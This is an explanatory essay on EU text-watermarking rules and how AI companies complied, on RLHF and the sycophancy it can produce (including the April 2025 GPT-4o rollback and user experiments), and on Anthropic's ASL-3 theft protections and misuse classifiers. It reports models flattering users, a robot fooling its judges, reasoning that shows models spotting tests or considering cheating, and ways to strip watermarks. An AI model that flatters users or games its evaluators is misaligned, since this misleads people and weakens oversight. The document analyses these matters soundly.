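In the third market, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now gives sellers in Europe a legal reason to mark text that their customers might prefer unmarked. Since 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI have had to ensure their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A later regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this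 is technically feasible", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide as EU transparency rules take effect*. Systems that only help with minor editing are exempt.

An organisation that publishes text to inform readers about matters of public interest has a separate duty to tell them if AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an edited AI draft without a label, even though the text may still carry a watermark.

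The European Commission supports the law with a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs and follows the code is presumed to be meeting its obligations. About 190 organisations had signed by August 2026, and 82 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the part on marking. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the code leaves out text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Short text carries little signal, so the exemption makes technical sense, but it covers most product reviews, social media comments and scammers' messages.

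A provider that breaks the marking rule can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law also reduces the problem in OpenAI's survey, because its large rivals have the same duty in Europe. But the law requires only what is technically feasible, and a company whose watermark disappears after light editing can argue that nothing better is. The company therefore has a stronger reason to have a watermark than to invest in a good one.

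Google signed the code with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear information. This concern applies more to visible labels than to invisible watermarks.

### How the companies complied

Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, on 14 August. It says it applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. Users outside Europe therefore got the watermark largely for technical reasons, and Anthropic could remove it for them without breaking European law.

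OpenAI was slower, and in August its marking still covered mainly images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. On 5 October it announced textGrain, a text watermark it would introduce over the following weeks for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models through its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI said it was starting in one region to have "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as quoted in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

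As a result, a teacher in Ohio has some protection against essays written with Claude but, by default, none against those written with ChatGPT. A company that generates fake reviews through OpenAI's programming interface can leave the watermark off unless another rule or contract requires it.

In some earlier methods, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so a user who repeats a question may keep getting the same answer. The design of textGrain addresses this problem. In an interview by Fan (2026) in *China Science Daily*, textGrain's lead author, Xiang Li, gave the example of a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Some keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and an equal number lower it to 30. The average across keys remains 50 per cent, and each key still leaves some randomness. OpenAI measures that randomness as *entropy*, which is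 1 bit for an even choice, 0.88 bits for a 70–30 split and zero for a fixed choice. It then limits how much entropy the watermark may use up. A higher limit makes the text easier to detect but the answers less varied.

The French developer Mistral published its own method on 2 December, the day the transition ended. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a system that keeps answers varied by choosing a different hidden set of keys for each request. In tests, the detector found 91 to 95 per cent of marked responses of 256 tokens, with a target of one false positive in 1,000. It did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain while reducing variety by a similar amount. Mistral ran the tests itself, but they show that text of about 190 words can carry a strong signal if nobody edits it. *TextSeal2* (2026) had introduced another method in October. Several new designs appeared within four months of the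 law taking effect, which suggests that it encouraged research, although academics had been working on the problem for years.

By early December Anthropic had also added the watermark to models released before August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including the much older Claude Opus 3. Text from six of them may not be marked reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

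The end of the transition changed less than some of the press suggested. A student can still hand in a short answer without a detectable mark, or reword a longer one. Yet Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, announced in the headline that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced. In Hungary, Gábor (2026), in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, declared an end to trickery with AI and asked whether students should be afraid. Fines would not have had time to change companies' behaviour by the end of the transition either. In August, The Next Web reported that the authorities responsible for enforcement were still building up capacity.

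### Who can check a text

| Developer | Text it marks by default | Who can use its detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
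| Google | Gemini output | Anyone, according to Susser and colleagues, who describe SynthID in general and not text in particular |

Parents, employers and readers who suspect that a text came from Claude or ChatGPT therefore usually can't check. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can obey the law while the person looking at the content learns nothing. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

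The companies have good reasons, as well as convenient ones, to be cautious about sharing detectors and keys. A cheat who can use a detector freely can keep editing an essay until the mark disappears. With most methods, anyone who obtains the key can also forge the mark, and could use it to make an innocent person's work look AI-generated. Researchers are working on detectors that the public can run without learning how to forge the mark, but Susser and colleagues cite theoretical results that suggest these would be easy to defeat.

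Keeping the detector private, however, forces outsiders to rely on the provider's own tool or testimony, as Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*. If a university disciplines a student because of OpenAI's detector, neither the university nor the student can check the result independently.

False positives are another reason not to give everyone access to the detector. OpenAI reports its results at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a teacher who checks ten essays each from 30 honest students should expect about three false alarms. The problem is worse where watermarked text is rare. Phan and colleagues imagine a million documents, 1,000 of them watermarked. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. At OpenAI's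 1 per cent rate, there would be nearly 10,000 wrong flags, more than ten for every correct one.

Even an approved user gets uncertain evidence. OpenAI published these results, which Rijo and Fan report:

| Text tested with OpenAI's detector | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
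| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced | 17% |

Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. These figures are lower than OpenAI's 99.9 per cent from 2024, though OpenAI may have used a different method and longer texts then. The new figures are more informative because they come with a text length and a false positive rate. The drop in detection after editing also casts doubt on OpenAI's earlier confidence about paraphrasing, at least for textGrain.

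A positive result doesn't prove that the AI wrote the text either. Anthropic's detector estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved, but it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A press officer who has Claude translate or tidy up a human-written statement may get a marked document. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the text may come from another company's model, which uses a different key.

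The watermark is most useful to people, such as propaganda researchers, who check long texts in bulk and can follow up with other evidence. It is much less useful to someone who has to judge a single page.

### Models that people run themselves

Text carries a watermark only if the software running the model adds one. A company that offers a chatbot controls that software. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model for anyone to download, so whoever runs it controls how it picks words. They can add a watermark with SynthID-Text, which Google has released as free software, or delete the few lines of code that apply one. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* identifies this as a basic limit on what Article 50 can achieve.

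The law reaches some open-source developers. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* describes Article 50 as the provision most relevant to the foundation's contributors. But a duty on a model's publisher doesn't control what other people later do with their own copies.

Some researchers try to build the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the mark remains whatever software runs the model. Phan and colleagues note that training the model further or merging it with another can weaken the mark. A user can also have an open-weight model rewrite marked text from Claude to try to remove the watermark. InfoQ reports that a free watermark-removal tool, which automatically rewrites parts of a text, received thousands of endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day.

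Before European law required watermarks, Brookings, an American research institute, argued that they could realistically identify most content from popular models but would be of limited use where the stakes were high. People's incentives support that judgement. Most people won't install another model to hide the origin of a routine email, so their text will keep its watermark. Someone running a fraud or a propaganda campaign has much more to gain from removing it, and can do so with free software.

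## Training on human feedback and the flattery it can produce

Most AI companies added text watermarks only when a law required them, but they adopted *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) without being required to. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want, and it spread because it also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. But people often like being agreed with, so RLHF can also produce *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than is warranted. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because of sycophancy.

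### How comparisons train a chatbot

A model that has only learned to predict the next word on web pages often continues a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into one that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The model then wrote four to nine answers to each request in a further set, and a contractor ranked them, which gave between six and 36 comparisons between pairs of answers for each request.

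OpenAI used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second program that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. The same curve turns a card payment's points into a probability of fraud. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

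The reward model's predictions are poor at first, and the software improves them by adjusting the model to make its average penalty as small as possible. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the contractor's actual choice. If the model gave answer A a 73 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B.

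The chatbot then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read them, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a great deal of training. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and a chatbot that pursues the score too far will find answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned by imitation:

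training score = *r* − *β* × ln(the answer's probability now / its probability before)

If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 2.3 × *β*. A larger *β* keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built on earlier work with human ratings. It was aimed at tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify, such as scrambling an egg. If a programmer specifies the goal slightly wrong, a robot may meet it and still ruin the egg. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI. In its best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same task and got a less elegant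 backflip.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, a model trained with this method on requests from OpenAI's customers. The main result was commercially striking because contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often, in 21 per cent of cases compared with 41 per cent.

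The contractors judged how well the models handled the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, so the comparison measured usefulness to those customers more than safety. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

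Ouyang and colleagues called any loss of performance from making a model safer an "alignment tax" and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Their own method had a low tax. They avoided most of the loss on standard tests by mixing in some of the original training text. The final training run used less than 2 per cent of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, though that figure leaves out the contractors' pay. A company could therefore get a much more attractive product, along with the safety benefits, for a small additional cost.

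ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT and added dialogues in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. The underlying model had finished training early that year.

People dispute how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as training on human feedback, and that human feedback mattered little to companies' profits at the time. A critic in the comments replied that it was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, arguing that its hostile answers made it commercially unviable. That example depends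 on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without human feedback.

InstructGPT's own tests support something in between, since imitation clearly improved the model and comparisons improved it further. A further comment in the discussion may explain why the second improvement was worth paying for. The commenter guessed that human feedback did more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad ones. An offensive chatbot embarrasses its maker, so in this case the company's interest and the public's largely coincide.

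### Adding users' approval to the score

Once a chatbot has customers, its developer can collect their reactions as well as the contractors' rankings. Suppose the developer adds user approval to the training score with a weight *w*:

score = quality + *w* × approval

A user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an invention that has obvious flaws. An honest answer has a quality of 2.0 and an approval of 0.4, while a flattering one has a quality of 1.5 and an approval of 0.9.

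| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.95 | Honest |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Tie |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | Flattering |

The flattering answer gets the higher total score once the weight on users' reactions goes above 1, even though the quality scores stay the same. A developer can therefore reward flattery without deciding to, simply by giving users' reactions more influence.

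Training can also turn a small lead in score into a strong preference, so a modest change in the weight near the tipping point can change the chatbot's behaviour abruptly. If training finds the best balance between the score and the penalty for change, it multiplies the odds of choosing one answer over another by *e* raised to the power of the difference in their scores divided by *β*. Suppose *β* is 0.05 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. At a weight of 0.8, the honest answer leads by 0.1 and the trained chatbot gives the flattering one 12 per cent of the time. At a weight of 1.2, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and the chatbot gives it 88 per cent of the time.

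### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025, and users soon reported that the chatbot was praising almost any idea. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive plans.

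OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had made the problem worse.

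OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a trial had seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

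On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to testers' judgement and users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when the trial results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce even small updates.

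These are OpenAI's own accounts, and the company described the second as an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. The accounts don't show that anyone set out to make ChatGPT more addictive, but they do show that OpenAI treated users' approval as both a training goal and a reason to release the model. Measuring users' approval is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned to please them too much.

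Users' attachment later made GPT-4o hard to withdraw altogether. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. The protesters may not have been typical of users, and they were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. But their subscriptions gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep a model that some users valued as much for its manner as for its answers.

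### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on how flattering answers affect people. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) names the models, which include GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and dates the tests to between March and August 2025.

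The models endorsed users' actions on average 49 per cent more often than people did. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

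The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. That figure alone doesn't prove flattery, because a model answering at random would score 50 per cent. A third set contained 6,560 statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions. The models typically took a clear position on only about 1,400 of these and endorsed 47 per cent of those, or roughly one in ten of the full set. Cheng and colleagues report that the models still endorsed actions far more often than people did when unclear answers were counted differently.

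Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

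| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The last experiment is the most realistic and found the smallest effect, about half a point on a seven-point scale of willingness to apologise, put things right or change. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received a flattering one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

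Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, put more trust in the model that wrote them and were more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it makes people want to come back.

The choice of comparison weakens that conclusion. The live chats compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable. Many people would prefer flattery to that, and some of the difference in apologies may come from the critical version making people more contrite. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version and say that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments clearly show that a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel can influence the person who asked for it, but not whether an ordinary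 chatbot leaves people more stubborn than asking nobody would.

### Whether people want more flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 participants hold short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They picked the flattering chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

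The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning.

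The chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap should have grown if flattery hardened people's views, and 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions had expected it to grow. People who talked to the chatbot also did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer. The most likely explanation is that it flattered them but still told them things they hadn't considered.

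A second version, instructed to be more sycophantic, was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. It brought people's choices together less than the ordinary version did, but it still didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that is weak.

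These results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like moderate flattery and dislike both extremes. The topics also differed. Someone deciding how to invest has a reason to want facts they lack, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want an ally, and the chatbot hears only their side.

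If people prefer a moderate amount of flattery, training on their approval will move a chatbot towards that amount and then stop. This is less alarming than a chatbot that flatters more every year, but the amount people enjoy most may still leave them less well informed than they could be.

Newer models fit this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot. They found no clear rise in sycophancy over time, but their results don't suggest it has gone away. The 29-point tilt towards the user's side is therefore a reasonable guide to how a typical model behaved by early 2026. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model tested by Cheng and colleagues endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

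### How much of the blame belongs to profit

Human judges can reward the wrong behaviour without any commercial pressure. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the judges until the researchers added lines to the picture to make depth easier to see. ChatGPT's early answers were too long partly because its trainers preferred answers that looked thorough. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises, as when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating and replied that there were many theories.

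Paid raters also somewhat prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, and that preferred answers are slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four collections of comparisons. Its own analysis of three collections found a weaker and less consistent pattern. Ties were common, and the strongest preference for agreement often appeared where the user was right. Agreeing with a correct statement is not flattery, so counting every preference for agreement as a fault overstates the problem. However, training can amplify even a small preference, as the calculation with *β* showed.

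The bias therefore arises without the profit motive, but the profit motive can affect how much weight it gets. OpenAI says its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check until the company gave its customers' clicks more influence. A researcher who discovers that raters are being fooled can change the task, as OpenAI did with the robot hand, but a company has less reason to correct an error that its customers enjoy.

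Flattery can also cost a company money. The April update brought OpenAI bad publicity and several days of repair work, and the participants who disliked the extra-flattering chatbot would presumably have been poor customers. But this pressure works best against flattery that people notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot often called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as those who talked to the critical one. An update that makes a chatbot take the user's side a little too often may therefore improve ratings without causing the scandal that praise for every idea would.

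Business customers may be more willing to pay for frankness. A company that asks a chatbot to check a contract loses money if the chatbot praises the draft and misses a mistake, which fits Amodei's argument that businesses want predictable tools. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested business buyers. The reasoning also assumes that the buyer wants what is best for the user. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. A law firm that uses a chatbot for its own work bears the losses from bad advice, but the owner of a companionship app may earn more when its chatbot gives users bad advice.

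### Harms that approval data cannot record

A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, usually moments after reading the answer, so it doesn't reflect harm to anyone else. If two sisters quarrel and a chatbot persuades one of them not to apologise, the other can't rate that advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An answer that helps a user harass or defraud someone may get excellent ratings, which is one reason companies need separate filters against dangerous requests. The chatbot's developer may even gain from such an answer, unlike the firms in Tsoy's model, which lose money when accidents happen.

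The people paid to rank answers don't represent these outsiders either. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia, and they couldn't see where an answer would be used. They could object to an obviously cruel answer, but they couldn't know if a reasonable-sounding one would end a friendship.

Users also give their ratings before some of the harms to them appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the effect in its title, which develops over time. A user can honestly rate every conversation highly while gradually losing patience with friends who disagree. A person who leaves a job on a chatbot's encouragement may approve of the advice for months before the money runs out.

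OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help with the second case, because that user will eventually be dissatisfied and know why. It would help less with the first, because someone who blames their friends has no complaint about the chatbot. It would do nothing for the sister who never got an apology. To detect those harms, somebody has to test the advice without relying on the user's opinion of it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require such tests before a model is released. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after April 2025 could partly meet this need, provided that a bad result can stop a launch that users would have liked.

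## Theft protection and misuse filters on the strongest models

Users may rate a dangerous answer highly, so developers of frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) add separate safeguards. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The theft protection guards the company's main asset as well as the public. The filter uses computing power and turns away some legitimate users, while most of its benefit goes to people who may never use Claude.

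Both are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. The policy called for ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain such weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out.

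### What the two safeguards do

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere without any filter or monitoring. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent such theft. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get short-term approval from a second person.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and an intruder can send out only 1 gigabyte an hour without setting off an alarm, copying the model would take almost six weeks, which gives staff time to notice. In 2025 Anthropic described these limits as preliminary.

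The filter is a language model used as a classifier. It reads requests and answers in real time and stops answers on a narrow range of topics. Anthropic wrote rules that separated prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated examples of each and trained the classifier on them. The filter is meant to stop the long series of exchanges an attacker would need, not to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic also runs slower checks for anything the filter missed and pays outsiders who report weaknesses.

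### The price of the filter

An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the costs of the two versions that followed:

| Version | Extra computation | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| First, February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38%, or about 1 in 260 |
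| Second, January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

A company that spends $10 billion a year answering requests would pay about $2.4 billion more to run the first version on every request, and $100 million more to run the second.

The saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap check, which reuses numbers the model computes anyway while writing its answer, screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more thorough classifier. The average cost is therefore

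cost of the cheap check + share sent on × cost of the thorough check

If the first check adds 0.2 per cent to the computation, the thorough one adds 40 per cent, and 2 per cent of exchanges need both, the two checks together add 0.2 + 0.02 × 40 = 1 per cent. Many false alarms from the first check are tolerable because each one leads to the second check instead of a refusal.

The cheaper system was also stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past the system, nobody found a method that produced full answers to all eight test questions. These are the company's own tests, but it had a reason to find weaknesses before its customers did.

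A low average error rate can hide a heavy burden on one group, as it did for people who upload free music to YouTube. Suppose biology laboratories send one in 200 requests but receive half of all wrongful refusals. If the filter wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of all requests, it would wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the laboratories' requests. Anthropic exempts some organisations from parts of the filter after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It offers this to organisations it already has a relationship with, so a large drug company is more likely to benefit than a student or a new laboratory.

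### Which thieves the standard covers

The security standard covers some kinds of thief and leaves out others:

| Possible thief | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Private groups | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing |
| States | Broad attacks that don't single out Anthropic | Attacks aimed specifically at Anthropic |
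| Employees | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic widened the last exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before the standard first applied to a model. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. How much it matters depends on how many employees can request access, and the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard to meet it.

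Commercial interest explains part of this list. The standard covers corporate spies, who could cost Anthropic many sales, but it also covers terrorists, who would not compete for its customers. Anthropic says it excludes targeted attacks by states because it expects further testing to confirm that the model adds little to the harm they can already do. That argument concerns weapons, but a state that stole the model could also give it to its own companies, so Anthropic's commercial interest would favour protection against states too. Cost better explains the exclusion, since a determined intelligence service is far harder to stop than a criminal gang.

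### Rivals who learn from a model's answers

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, the competitor asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said it was using classifiers to recognise such traffic and had tightened its checks on some kinds of account.

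These measures directly protect Anthropic's revenue. They may also protect the public, because a copied model may not have the original's filters. One observer, Roger Dearnaley, guessed in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation significantly harder and that Chinese companies were falling behind as a result.

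Companies also hide part of what their models write. Many models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and a rival can learn a lot from those steps. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and listed "competitive advantage" among its motives. For safety, OpenAI also wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works best if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable to users.

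The company's own staff can still read a model's hidden reasoning, but outside researchers lose useful evidence. A model's answer may look harmless even though its reasoning shows that it recognised a test or considered cheating. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. This could reduce the problem for evaluators a company chooses, but not for academics who have only the public product.

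### Why companies pay for misuse filters

Anthropic built a misuse filter before any American law on frontier models was in force, even though a company might not be expected to build a filter that mostly benefits strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

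One reason for a company to filter misuse is that a large enough catastrophe would hurt the company too. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a $1 trillion company $10, and an attack traced to its model would destroy the company. It then gains by refusing any request with more than a one in 100 billion chance of leading to such an attack. If the attack did $20 trillion of damage, a company that counted everyone's losses would refuse any request with more than a one in 2 trillion chance. The company is 20 times too lenient because it can't lose more than it is worth, but it still has a strong reason to filter if its managers take the danger seriously and expect people to trace the attack.

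By the same reasoning, a company has much less incentive to filter out help with ordinary fraud, because each loss is small and hard to trace. In May 2025 the ASL-3 filter covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic said these measures were not meant to address misuse unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticises this focus on future catastrophes, and the institute notes that people have used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to make malware. Anthropic has a separate usage policy for such misuse, so the narrow filter does not mean the company permits it.

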